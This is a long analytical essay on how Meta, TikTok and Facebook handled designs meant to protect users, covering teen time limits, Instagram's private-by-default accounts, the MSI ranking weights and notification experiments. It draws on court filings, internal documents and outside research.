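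The researchers' participants also chose their own limits. A person who decides on 40 minutes has presumably thought about why, while TikTok gave the same 60 minutes to a 13-year-old who used the app for half an hour a day and a 17-year-old who used it for four hours. But choice can't be the whole explanation, because people also choose their own limits in Screen Time and Take a Break, and very few teenagers used Take a Break.

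The most likely causes are commitment and ease of override, which are closely connected. Under the next-day rule, people could make a decision in the morning that they couldn't easily undo at 11 p.m., when they would most want to. TikTok's passcode takes only a few seconds to enter, so a tired teenager still has to decide whether to stop. The comparison can't prove this explanation because the two tools differ in so many ways, but the explanation is consistent with TikTok's conclusion, in an internal document, that minors lack the "executive function to control their screen time".

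The experiment also helps explain why an advertising company might avoid such a tool. A 16% fall in teenagers' use would have exceeded TikTok's 5% guardrail and triggered the redesign it planned for any drop above 10%. Use might also stay lower after the limit was removed. In another part of the experiment, the researchers paid people to use social media less for a few weeks, and their use stayed lower after the payments stopped because their habits had weakened. TikTok evidently considered this possibility, since it planned to withhold its time tools from some users for longer to measure the tools' effect on long-term retention.

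### From reminders to enforced limits

Companies have kept adding reminders. Google introduced Pause Point, another tool against overuse, on its Pixel 11 phones in 2026, and OpenAI has put break reminders in ChatGPT. In September 2024, Instagram moved teenagers into Teen Accounts with stricter default settings. Mosseri told the court that this made Take a Break's earlier low uptake "entirely moot". Colorado's lawyer answered that Instagram made the change only after the states had sued.

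It is unclear whether Take a Break itself became the default. Meta's figures for it stop a week after Teen Accounts launched, and Meta's table of current settings marks the feature as not applicable. Teenagers got a notification after 60 minutes of use in a day, which Meta's Jennifer Hanley described as "encouraging them to leave the platform" in WTOP's *Meta expands teen accounts to Facebook and Messenger* (2025). They can dismiss it and keep scrolling. Meta says that 97% of teenagers under 16 stay within the accounts' restrictions, but that can include teenagers who dismiss the notification every evening. No test of the notification's effect has been published. The closest evidence is TikTok's result for a default also set at 60 minutes, which suggests that this reminder, too, remains in place but has little effect.

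Parents who supervise an account can set a limit that actually blocks the app, but in March 2025 only 0.38% of young American users had a supervised account. The strictest version of the tool was opt-in for parents as well as teenagers.

Meta agreed in an August 2026 settlement with the states to limit teenagers to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined and to block most features between midnight and 6 a.m., according to Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures*. Break prompts will appear by default every 15 minutes. Meta will also hide like counts from teenagers by default, which it declined to do after Project Daisy. A New Mexico court separately ordered a limit of 90 hours a month.

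The two-hour limit won't affect the many teenagers who already spend less than two hours a day on the two apps, and it matters most for heavy users. In one undated internal count, 407,000 American teenagers spent more than 28 hours a week on Instagram, or over four hours a day. A 5% reduction would have cut about 12 minutes from a four-hour day, while the new limit would cut at least two hours, provided that Meta identifies these users as teenagers and they don't open a second account. The limit lasts five years. If YouTube and TikTok adopt the same restrictions, it will last ten, and Meta says it will lower the limit to one hour per app.

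## Private accounts by default for teenagers on Instagram

Once a teenager's account is private, it keeps strangers out without any further decision from its owner, whereas a reminder to stop scrolling fails when a tired teenager dismisses it. In 2019, a Meta researcher recommended making accounts private by default for all teenagers on Instagram, and the company did so in 2024.

### What a private account blocks

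Anyone can follow a public Instagram account and look at its photos. The owner of a private account approves each follower, and only those followers can see the posts. Suppose Instagram recommends a 14-year-old's account to a 40-year-old man she doesn't know. If the account is public, he can look through her photos, work out which school she goes to and mention it in a message. If it is private, he has to send a follow request, which she can ignore.

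Instagram made many such recommendations. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) cites an internal document from June 2019, which reported that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to groomers were teenagers. (A groomer is an adult who wins a child's trust to abuse them.) In 2023, a recommendation tool suggested nearly 2 million minors to groomers in three months, and 22% of those suggestions led to a follow request. This comes from an internal document quoted in Lieff Cabraser's *Plaintiffs' Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief for school districts suing Meta and other social media companies.

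Meta's researchers noted in 2019 that strangers could reach the owners of private accounts by tagging them, mentioning them or sending direct messages. A default that protects teenagers from strangers therefore has to limit messages as well as hide posts.

Very few teenagers turn on these protections themselves. Only 0.08% of young users turned on a tool that limited comments and messages from strangers. Vaishnavi Jayakumar, Instagram's former head of safety and well-being, testified that most users keep the default settings "until they are in a moment of crisis".

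### Why Instagram said no in 2020

In August 2018, the Meta executive Guy Rosen warned Mosseri by email that a man could look up a girl on Instagram or Facebook and start messaging her. "That is where all the bad stuff happens," he wrote. A year later, Meta's researchers interviewed Instagram users in Los Angeles, and almost all of them thought younger and new users should start with private accounts. The researcher in charge recommended making all teenagers' accounts private by default and limiting tags, mentions and group messages from strangers.

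Meta asked its growth team, which works to increase the number of users, how making teenagers' accounts private by default would affect use of Instagram. One person replied that it would "likely smash engagement". By early 2020, the team had estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year (those who use the app at least once a month), according to deposition testimony that Lieff Cabraser cites. In April, the well-being researchers learned that Instagram would not create any new default settings for private accounts.

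The proposal came back in August 2020. The policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all recommended launching it immediately. Only the growth team objected, forecasting 2.2% fewer daily active teenagers in five years. Instagram did not launch it, and an employee later wrote that the company had "scrapped" the idea "due to growth concerns".

The growth team expected the default to reduce the number of teenagers using Instagram on a given day in 2025 by 2.2%. An employee called the forecast loss "HUGE", and companies that celebrate gains of half a percent would probably agree. This forecast can't be checked against the other one, because it measures the loss of daily users after five years, while the other measures monthly users lost per year. Instagram has not published measured results from an A/B test of the full default like the one it ran for hidden like counts.

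The reasoning behind the forecasts is plausible, though. A teenager with a private account gains fewer followers, so she gets fewer likes and comments and fewer notifications about them. In a May 2020 presentation that the New Mexico court cites, Meta staff called interactions "the currency" of Instagram for teenagers. They showed fewer notifications leading to fewer sessions, and fewer sessions leading to less time spent. A private account also reduces contact with strangers, some of which the growth team wanted.

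Teenagers bring in the least money, but Meta also valued them as future adults, so it had good reason to protect its number of teenage users. This may explain the size of the objection. Staff wrote that people who joined Facebook at about 10 to 12 stayed longer than any other age group. In January 2021, a Meta researcher recommended prioritizing teenagers because they act as "catalysts" who influence how their siblings and parents use the apps, according to Tech Digest's *1 in 5 teens report unwanted nudity on Instagram*.

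### What the plaintiffs infer and how Meta replies

The documents show who recommended what, and several employees gave growth as the reason for the refusal. The school districts' lawyers sometimes claim more than this evidence shows. Meta had estimated that private defaults would prevent 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day in Instagram's direct messages. The lawyers multiplied this by 365 and accused Meta of facilitating 1.9 billion unwanted interactions "between adults and minors" in a year.

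Most of those interactions were probably less serious than the accusation suggests. *Instagram head confronted at N.M. trial* (Dinzeo and Swift, 2026) reports that Instagram recorded 500,000 victims of "inappropriate interactions with children" a day in 2020. To reach 5.4 million, each victim would have had to average almost 11 such interactions a day. The rest may have included messages from other teenagers or spam, such as the fake accounts offering sex videos that one 14-year-old described to Meta's researchers. Even so, half a million children a day is terrible, and the case for private accounts by default does not depend on the 5.4 million figure.

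The lawyers also point out that two researchers wrote an internal note defending the April 2020 refusal, and that one of them was promoted a month later. The timing suggests a reward but doesn't prove one. The instructions for the note are stronger evidence, because leaders asked the researchers for "a story that frames our decision that we've already made".

According to the note, limits on strangers would stop new users from forming "positive connections with people they don't know". This concern has some merit, since a teenager who draws or plays the guitar may want an audience, but she could still have chosen a public account if accounts were private by default. The researchers privately thought Meta should "man up and default people".

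Mosseri argues in his defence that Meta introduced other protections in the meantime, including limits on adults messaging teenagers and systems that flag risky accounts (Malwarebytes, *Instagram flagged explicit messages to minors in 2018*, 2026). The limits on messages began in 2021, so they can't explain why Meta refused private defaults in 2020. *Meta's 'historical reluctance' to protect children on Instagram laid bare* (Ortutay, 2024) reports that Meta also accused New Mexico of relying on "selective quotes and cherry-picked documents". That objection has little force against a document that records five teams in favour of a launch and one against.

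Meta staff moved faster when another company had power over Meta. After someone solicited an Apple executive's 12-year-old on Instagram in 2020, employees scrambled to respond because they feared Apple might remove the app from its App Store.

### The partial defaults of 2021

In March 2021, Instagram announced that adults could no longer message teenagers who didn't follow them. That year it also began making accounts private by default for new users under 16, or under 18 in some countries. Teenagers under 16 who already had public accounts only got a notification encouraging them to switch to private ones, according to Meta's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026).

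The sign-up screen asked new users to choose a public or a private account, with "private" already selected, so even for them this was not quite a default. Anchorage Daily News' *As Meta chased younger users for Facebook and Instagram* (2023), a Washington Post investigation, attributes this compromise to the growth team's resistance. It made the dispute public two years before the school districts' brief. Jayakumar testified that Meta knew a preselected option would produce fewer private accounts than a default people could change only by looking for the setting.

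Meta spokesman Andy Stone told the Post that eight in ten young people accepted the private option in internal tests. That is far more than the 35% who left like counts hidden, so users' dislike of the feature doesn't explain this delay.

The 2021 version also missed many teenagers. It did not switch existing accounts, and it couldn't recognise children who had lied about their age. Meta estimated that 30% to 40% of teenagers on its platforms had registered as adults. One employee complained that the feature was "about looking good to regulators" and had "no detectable benefit on integrity metrics", which track harmful behaviour. If it had no detectable benefit, the most likely reason is that it covered so few of the teenagers at risk. In a survey in July 2021, 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 said they had received an unwanted sexual advance on the app in the previous seven days.

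The limit on messages also had gaps. In February 2022, staff discovered that half of all message requests to teenagers still came from adults. The block did not apply to senders who had stated no age or whose age Meta couldn't predict. It also didn't apply to people outside the United States who claimed to be teenagers, and a groomer could easily lie about that. The company had told the public that such messages were impossible, but staff conceded internally that there were "many gaps in fulfilling our promise".

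Under the four outcomes used here, Instagram dropped private-by-default in 2020 and launched it in weakened form in 2021.

### The delayed filter for nude images

Rosen's 2018 email also mentioned men who sent pictures of their genitals to strangers. About six years later, Instagram introduced a filter that runs on the phone and detects and blurs explicit images in teenagers' direct messages. Perez (2026), in *Instagram head pressed on lengthy delay to launch teen safety features*, dates the filter to April 2024, while Malwarebytes dates its rollout to September 2024.

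In an internal survey, about 19% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had seen unwanted nudity or sexual images on Instagram. Stone said that this figure came from users' answers, not a review of posts. That caveat is reasonable, although a survey is also the natural way to find out what people didn't want to see. The figure covers more than direct messages, so it doesn't show how many images an earlier filter would have blurred.

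The filter is weaker evidence of commercial pressure than the private-account default, because Malwarebytes describes a long delay but no forecast that Instagram would lose users by blurring images.

### What changed with Teen Accounts

Instagram introduced Teen Accounts in September 2024. They are private by default, and only people the teenager follows or is already connected to can message, tag or mention them. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. By the end of the year, Instagram had applied the private defaults to existing teenage users as well as new ones, and in 2025 Meta extended Teen Accounts to Facebook and Messenger. These changes put in place most of what the researcher had recommended in 2019.

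It is less clear why Meta changed its mind. It announced the change about a year after dozens of states had sued it and shortly before a congressional hearing on the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill that would make social media companies responsible for harm caused by their designs. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) argues that Meta wanted to reassure lawmakers that they did not need to regulate it. The timing supports this, but the internal documents that might confirm it are not public.

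### Whether the protections work

The same Fairplay report contains the most thorough outside test of Instagram's safety features. Béjar, the former Meta engineering director, ran the first tests in March 2025 and more in June and July with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a university research group. The testers set up accounts as a teenager, a parent and a stranger trying to reach teenagers. They left the teenager's default settings on and checked whether each feature worked as Meta had announced.

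Meta's website listed 53 safety features, and the team tested 47. The team rated a feature red if it no longer existed or if a tester could get around it in under three minutes, yellow if it worked with serious limitations, and green if it worked as described.

| Rating | All 47 features | The 24 features about contact and conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 (64%) | 13 (54%) |
| Yellow | 9 (19%) | 6 (25%) |
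| Green | 8 (17%) | 5 (21%) |

The most serious finding was that in March 2025, six months after Teen Accounts launched, adults could still message teenagers who did not follow them. Meta appears to have fixed this later. But Instagram also encouraged teenagers to follow adults they didn't know, and the rules allow adults to message teenagers who follow them. Instagram's recommendations can therefore undo part of the default's protection.

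The 64% is not a failure rate for Teen Accounts. It gives every feature equal weight, including old ones that Instagram had abandoned, such as Take a Break. Under the three-minute rule, a teenager evading her own settings also counts much the same as a stranger getting past them, though a stranger doing so is far worse. Fairplay acknowledges that the tests show whether a protection can fail, not how often it does.

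The testers were not neutral either. Fairplay campaigns for the Kids Online Safety Act, and Béjar is one of Meta's best-known critics. Meta called the report "misleading" and "speculative", according to San Antonio Observer's *Instagram's 'Deliberate Design Choices' Make It Unsafe for Teens, Report Finds*. "Speculative" may fairly describe some of what the report says about Meta's motives, but not the tests, which checked observable results, such as whether a message from an adult's account arrived. The testers also kept screen recordings. No comparable audit seems to have appeared since.

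Meta's figure of 97% of teenagers under 16 staying within the restrictions doesn't show how many would choose to stay, because they need a parent's permission to leave. The older figure of eight in ten is better evidence of their preferences, because those users could have picked a public account with one tap. Neither figure includes teenagers who have registered as adults. If they still make up 30% to 40% of teenage users, and Meta's age-estimation software misses them, about a third of teenage users don't have the default.

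Private accounts by default now count as a design Meta has kept for the users it recognises as teenagers. The limits on messages have a worse record. They failed in 2022 and again in 2025 while Meta was telling parents that they worked.

In the August 2026 settlement with the states, Meta agreed to keep teenagers' accounts private by default, and the New Mexico court separately ordered it to maintain that protection. EPIC, a privacy organisation, objects that many of the settlement's terms overlap with what Meta already claimed to offer, but sees value in making them enforceable. Meta must also introduce age checks by an outside company within a year, according to MLex's *Meta agrees to implement age assurance within a year* (2026). These checks could extend the private default to many of the teenagers registered as adults. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media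 use* (2026) reports that an independent auditor will have access to the company's data and publish summaries of its findings. The auditor could use that data to measure how often adult strangers still reach teenagers, which Fairplay could not do with its test accounts.

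## Feed ranking and notifications at Facebook

Users can see whether an account is private or a like count is hidden, but not how Facebook decides which posts come first in their feeds. The company can change the order for billions of people by editing a few numbers, and in January 2018 it announced that it would change the order for the sake of users' well-being. Its researchers later found that the new numbers moved angry and divisive posts up the feed, and they proposed corrections, some of which Facebook made. In an experiment with notifications, people who received fewer of them spent less time on Facebook at first, but after a year they were spending more than the control group.

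### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens Facebook, software predicts how likely she is to like each available post, comment on it, share it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight, a number that expresses how much the company values that action, and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

The posts with the highest scores go to the top. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that a sum like this is typically the core of a platform's ranking, though hundreds of other terms may adjust it. The review came out of a day-long workshop that included staff from seven platforms.

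Suppose Facebook can put one of two posts at the top of a woman's feed, either her cousin's wedding photo or a stranger's claim that a political party wants to destroy the family. The percentages and equal weights below are invented, but the weights of 1, 5 and 30 come from a points system that Facebook used in 2018.

| | Wedding photo | Political post |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she likes it | 20% | 6% |
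| Chance that she reacts with an emoji | 2% | 4% |
| Chance that she writes a substantial comment | 1% | 3% |
| Score if the weights are 1, 1 and 1 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Score if the weights are 1, 5 and 30 | 0.60 | 1.16 |

The photo scores well above the political post when all three actions count equally. Under the 2018 weights, the political post scores almost twice as much as the photo, with the same predictions about the woman. Most of its score comes from the 3% chance that she will comment, which adds 0.90 because each comment is worth 30 points. She might comment only to tell the stranger that he is wrong, but the formula would give that comment as many points as a congratulation.

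### Meaningful Social Interactions

In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, announced that Facebook would give priority to posts that started conversations, especially among friends and family. Facebook called the change "Meaningful Social Interactions", or MSI. Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and warned that he expected time spent and some measures of engagement to fall. As they described it, MSI was an ambitious ethical design pattern.

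On 31 January 2018, Facebook (2018) told investors that it had reduced time spent by roughly 50 million hours a day. The reduction came from a decision, made before MSI, to show fewer viral videos in the last quarter of 2017. It was about 5% of all time spent on the site, according to WGBH (2018). Across 1.4 billion daily users, it averaged about two minutes each per day.

A 5% fall is several times what most of the guardrails described so far would allow, yet Facebook's advertising revenue for the quarter was 48% higher than a year earlier. Reuters' *Facebook forecasts rising ad sales despite dip in usage* quotes the analyst Michael Pachter, who noted that average revenue per ad had risen a lot. Revenue might have grown even faster without the lost time, but rapid growth evidently made any loss easy to bear.

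MSI also had a commercial purpose, although Zuckerberg presented it as a sacrifice. Drawing on internal documents, Metz reported for CNN Business that the company drew up the MSI plan in December 2017 because people were commenting on, liking and resharing posts less than before. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article also based on internal documents, describes a fear that users might eventually leave altogether. In a training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and added, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

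That is a decent argument for ethical design in general, and there is nothing wrong with a change that serves both users and the company. The trouble was that Facebook measured success with a points system that did not distinguish kind comments from hostile ones. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or message earned 30. Multipliers then raised or lowered the points according to how close the two people were. If a post from a close relative counted double, for example, the wedding photo would score 1.20 and return to the top of the feed.

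MSI worked by the company's own measures. In tests in August 2018, time spent fell as predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved.

The evidence of a benefit to users is much weaker. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in general well-being between those who had the new ranking and a holdout group that Facebook had kept on the old ranking for six months. In another test, MSI increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. Yet when data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many felt that their feeds had got worse. Ranking changes rarely move broad measures such as well-being by enough to detect, so the well-being survey doesn't prove that MSI failed to help anyone, but it does mean that Facebook could not detect the benefit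 it had announced.

### What the new weights rewarded

In autumn 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that its most divisive articles were going viral while its pieces on animals and self-care did poorly. His example was a list called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had attracted 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Peretti had a stake in the ranking, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's data scientists took his complaint seriously and cited it in a memo about the "unhealthy side effects" of the ranking.

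Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Parties have a reason to blame Facebook for their own negativity, so this is weak evidence about cause. Facebook's analysis of its own data is better evidence. Its researchers wrote that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares", which MSI rewarded. Nieman Lab (2021), summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that data scientists confirmed a link between angry reactions and misinformation in 2019.

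One likely reason Facebook did not foresee this, despite its heavy use of A/B tests, is that an A/B test of ranking gives two groups of readers different weights but the same supply of posts. If a party writes angrier posts to suit the new weights, readers on the old weights can see those posts too, so comparing the groups misses much of the harm. Facebook could therefore have had encouraging test results while publishers were making everybody's feed worse. Cunningham and colleagues give a similar warning about tests of chronological feeds, which measured the effects on viewers but not on the people who write the posts.

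### Which corrections Facebook made

Facebook had given every emoji reaction, including the angry one, five times the weight of a like. A staff member asked at the time whether this would fill the feed with controversial posts. A proposal to reduce the weight failed at the last moment in 2019, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*, although the company later lowered it to one and a half times a like. By September 2020, reactions were worth between 0 and 2 points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*.

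When Facebook set the weight of the angry reaction to zero, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity did not change. Managers had hesitated for fear of losing engagement. They couldn't have been sure in 2019 that this fear was unfounded, but they could have found out with an A/B test.

Another correction failed because it was too weak for the highest-scoring posts. If Facebook's software classified a post as harmful, it could halve the post's score. The average post scored a few hundred points, but a few scored as much as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to reach the top of a feed. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. (Facebook used "civic" for posts about politics and social issues.) Until somebody noticed, the demotions stayed in place but had little effect on the posts that most needed them.

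Comments and reshares were harder to deal with, because MSI was designed to encourage them. In the worked example, the political post would still outscore the wedding photo by 0.96 to 0.50 if emoji reactions counted for nothing. Data scientists focused on a part of the algorithm called "downstream MSI", which boosted a post if people further along a chain of reshares seemed likely to comment on it or share it. In tests, weakening this boost for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false information, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

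Anna Stepanov, who led the team, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other topics. In an April 2020 memo she reported that he was open to a test but had set a condition: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

Facebook had introduced MSI as a better goal than time spent, one that would protect users from mindless scrolling. Two years later MSI was working as a guardrail, and a change meant to protect users from false and divisive posts could not go ahead if it lowered the MSI score. It probably would, because such posts attracted so many comments and reshares. The imaginary pause screen failed for the same reason, since it reduced what the company had decided to protect. MSI itself is closest to "kept in name", because Facebook kept the metric and the points but the improvement in well-being never appeared in its data.

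### Facebook's defence

In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), Facebook's vice president of global affairs, accused the newspaper of cherry-picking quotations and denied that the company ignored inconvenient research. He argued that some proposals have trade-offs that are worse than the problem they are meant to solve. He has a point, and the changes to civic and health posts show that Facebook did not ignore its researchers completely. But he gave no details of the ranking dispute. The trade-off in Stepanov's memo was between reducing false information and keeping comments and reshares, and the company would have to explain why comments and reshares mattered more.

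Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone argued that a ranking change did not cause the world's divisions. Experiments during the 2020 US election give him some support. Removing reshared posts from some users' feeds reduced the proportion of political content by nearly 20% and lowered clicks and reactions, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* reports that none of the feed changes in these experiments had a substantive effect on political polarisation.

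There is therefore no good evidence that Facebook's ranking makes its users hate each other, at least over a few months. The researchers' more modest complaint was that the weights showed people more false and angry posts. The reshare experiment tends to confirm this, because people without reshares saw less from untrustworthy sources. The experiments also could not measure how MSI had changed what parties and publishers wrote, for the same reason that Facebook's own tests could not.

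### Posts that users called "bad for the world"

In 2020, Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. The posts that reached the most people were more likely to be rated bad, according to the New York Times article *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020). A team then trained a model to predict users' answers and used it to rank the "bad" posts lower in the feed.

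With the first version, people saw fewer objectionable posts but also opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," staff wrote in a summary, and they tried again. The new version, which Facebook approved, demoted a larger set of posts, but less strongly. It left more objectionable posts in people's feeds than the first version had, but did not reduce sessions or time spent.

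The strength of a demotion can determine whether a post loses its position in the feed. Halving the score of the political post in the earlier example would lower it from 1.16 to 0.58, just below the wedding photo, while a 20% reduction would leave it at 0.93, still on top. A mild demotion doesn't change the position of a post that leads by a wide margin, and those are often the posts that reach the most people.

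This is among the clearest cases of a weakened design in the public record, because the staff who ran the test gave the reason themselves. A Facebook spokesman, Joe Osborne, replied that the company never changes the News Feed solely because of the effect on time spent. Facebook could follow that rule and still reject almost any change that reduced sessions. The Times gives no figures for either version, so outsiders can't tell whether Facebook gave up a lot of protection to avoid a small loss or a little protection to avoid a large one.

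The survey question also had a political advantage. Cunningham and colleagues report that, according to former employees, Facebook chose the phrase "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. A company that demotes posts its users dislike can avoid some of the criticism it would get for deciding what is true.

Facebook intervened more strongly after the November 2020 election, when Zuckerberg agreed to give much more weight to a secret score for the quality of news publishers. The change made mainstream outlets such as CNN and NPR more visible and highly partisan pages less visible. When employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay, Rosen, the executive in charge of the work, answered that Facebook had never planned to make the change permanent.

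Ethical designs also met obstacles other than engagement. Policy executives vetoed a tool that would have notified people who had interacted with false news, because they feared it would mostly notify readers of right-wing sites, according to two people who knew of the discussions. They also restricted a tool for demoting posts that provoke hateful comments. Rosen denied that either decision was based on politics or lost usage. He said that the notifications had been less effective than hoped and that the other tool could punish publishers for what their followers wrote. His second objection is sensible, since trolls could have gotten a rival's posts demoted by filling the comments with abuse.

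### What happened to the political demotions

Facebook went further on politics in 2021. In February it announced in *Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021) that it would reduce political content in people's feeds. Stepanov was the manager whose broader proposal Zuckerberg had turned down the year before. Also in 2021, the company stopped using predicted comments and shares to boost civic posts. For political posts, Facebook had accepted its researchers' argument. Lars Backstrom, who oversaw News Feed ranking, explained that for sensitive topics the drawbacks of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits.

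In January 2025, Meta reversed course and announced that it would phase political content back into Facebook, Instagram and Threads and recommend it according to each person's interests (Xinhua, *Meta to phase back in political content on Facebook, Instagram, Threads*, 2025). The company had cut political content because users asked for less of it, and was now restoring it to meet demand. Both explanations could be honest, since some users want politics and others don't, but they can't justify the same default.

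Facebook's users can still choose to see less political content by changing a default setting, according to a note that Meta added to Stepanov and Gupta's post in May 2025. Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content*, which the company updated in September 2025, confirms that it will treat political posts more like any others. The demotion that once covered everyone is therefore now opt-in. On most platforms at the workshop, at most a few percent of users touch any control over ranking. If Facebook's users behave similarly, the demotion now applies to few of them.

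### Sending fewer notifications

Ethical design looks even harder to sustain in notifications than in ranking, because notifications exist largely to bring people back. A slide in Meta's May 2020 presentation about teenagers linked fewer notifications to less time spent. According to New Mexico's First Judicial District Court, the expert witness Damon McCoy testified that people inside Meta considered "low value" notifications a dark pattern.

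For more than a year, Facebook sent some users fewer notifications, limiting them to those it judged relevant. Time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the direction of both effects but not their size. Most A/B tests in the industry run for two weeks or less, and a test of that length would probably have counted against the change.

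The experiment does not refute the slide, because the slide was about teenagers on Instagram and the experiment took place on Facebook. The slide may also be correct about the first few months. But anyone who used it to predict the long-term effect of restraint could have predicted a loss where there was a gain.

Use may have recovered because people who receive a lot of worthless notifications learn to ignore them or switch them off for good. If the phone buzzes only when a friend has written, people have a reason to check it. *Should I send this notification?* (2022) describes an experiment that fits this explanation. A model that took users' later behaviour into account sent significantly fewer notifications, and people opened a much higher proportion of them. The number of daily users also rose. When the researchers allowed more notifications without the model, daily use rose slightly.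 The company also seemed able to reach fewer people with notifications, but that effect was not statistically significant.

According to Meta (2022), Instagram also sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement. It switched from a model that predicted who would click on a notification to one that predicted how much difference the notification would make.

Two invented users illustrate the change in Instagram's notification model. Ana has a 90% chance of opening Instagram today, or 92% if she gets a notification. Ben has a 20% chance, or 35% with a notification. Under the old model, Instagram would favour Ana because she clicks on nearly everything. Under the new one, it notifies Ben instead. Instagram annoys fewer people and loses very few visits, but Ben may be staying away on purpose. A company can send fewer notifications overall while aiming the rest at the people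 whose behaviour they change most. Facebook still predicts how likely someone is to open the app after a notification, according to Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system*.

The notification experiments are encouraging mainly because they showed that Facebook could remove worthless interruptions, which is a real benefit, without reducing use in the long run. But nobody asked whether the people who ended up spending more time on Facebook were glad they did.

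The recovery isn't guaranteed, either. When Pinterest added badges, which draw attention to something new in an app, daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. An early test would have made the badges look almost three times as valuable as they were, but removing them would still have reduced Pinterest's daily users.

### Ranking by quality and by what people say they want

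Showing the newest posts first, instead of ranking them by predicted comments and clicks, had discouraging results in the 2020 election experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that a roughly chronological feed reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. It also increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, because it lacked much of the normal feed's filtering against low-quality content.

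A better alternative is to keep the weighted sum and add terms for things other than engagement. One such term is a quality score, which might penalize a post as clickbait regardless of who sees it. Facebook tested its quality terms by removing many of them for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw around 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube saw a similar pattern when it demoted "trashy" videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, a loss nearly as large as the gain Kuaishou promoted as a headline result, but within three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group.

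Like the notification experiment, these cases give a company a selfish reason to show restraint, but they are exceptions. The 26 experts at the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe agreed that short-term and long-term effects usually go in the same direction, and that reversals get more attention than they deserve because they are interesting. Netflix researchers found that in 95% of 200 A/B tests, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months. The experts thought reversals were more likely in a few areas, including changes to content quality. This is plausible, because people who click on rubbish and regret it may eventually stop coming. That reasoning gives little reason to expect a reversal for a strict time limit, which reduces use by design.

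Platforms can also ask people what they want. Few users will answer many surveys, so companies ask a small random sample whether a post was worth their time and train a model to predict everyone else's answers. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 review's workshop already did this. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. The predictions can be crude. At one platform, their correlation with people's actual answers was about 0.2, so they accounted for only about 4% of the variation. Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models was associated with higher user retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this.

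Facebook had some success with a cruder signal, clicks on the X in the corner that hides a post. Users gave negative feedback only about 0.5% as often as positive feedback. But when Facebook trained a model on these clicks and used its predictions in ranking, the "worth your time" measure improved by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral content became 8% to 10% less common. This suggests that companies can get around the low uptake that made so many opt-in tools ineffective by learning from the few people who use a control and using the results to help everyone.

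The best outside evidence on stated preferences comes from Twitter. Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They collected two sets of tweets for each user, the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

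The political tweets the algorithm chose expressed far more anger than the newest ones, by 0.75 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary.) People liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political choices less, by 0.18. Users who complain about political content may object less to politics than to the kind of political post that engagement ranking selects. If so, Meta's removal of the weight on comments was a better remedy than its decision to show less politics, and restoring political posts under ordinary engagement ranking could bring the complaints back.

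Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's tweets by whether the person had wanted to see more like them. The feed became less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. People apparently preferred a feed that was both more pleasant and more one-sided. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favor of the less hostile one, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided.

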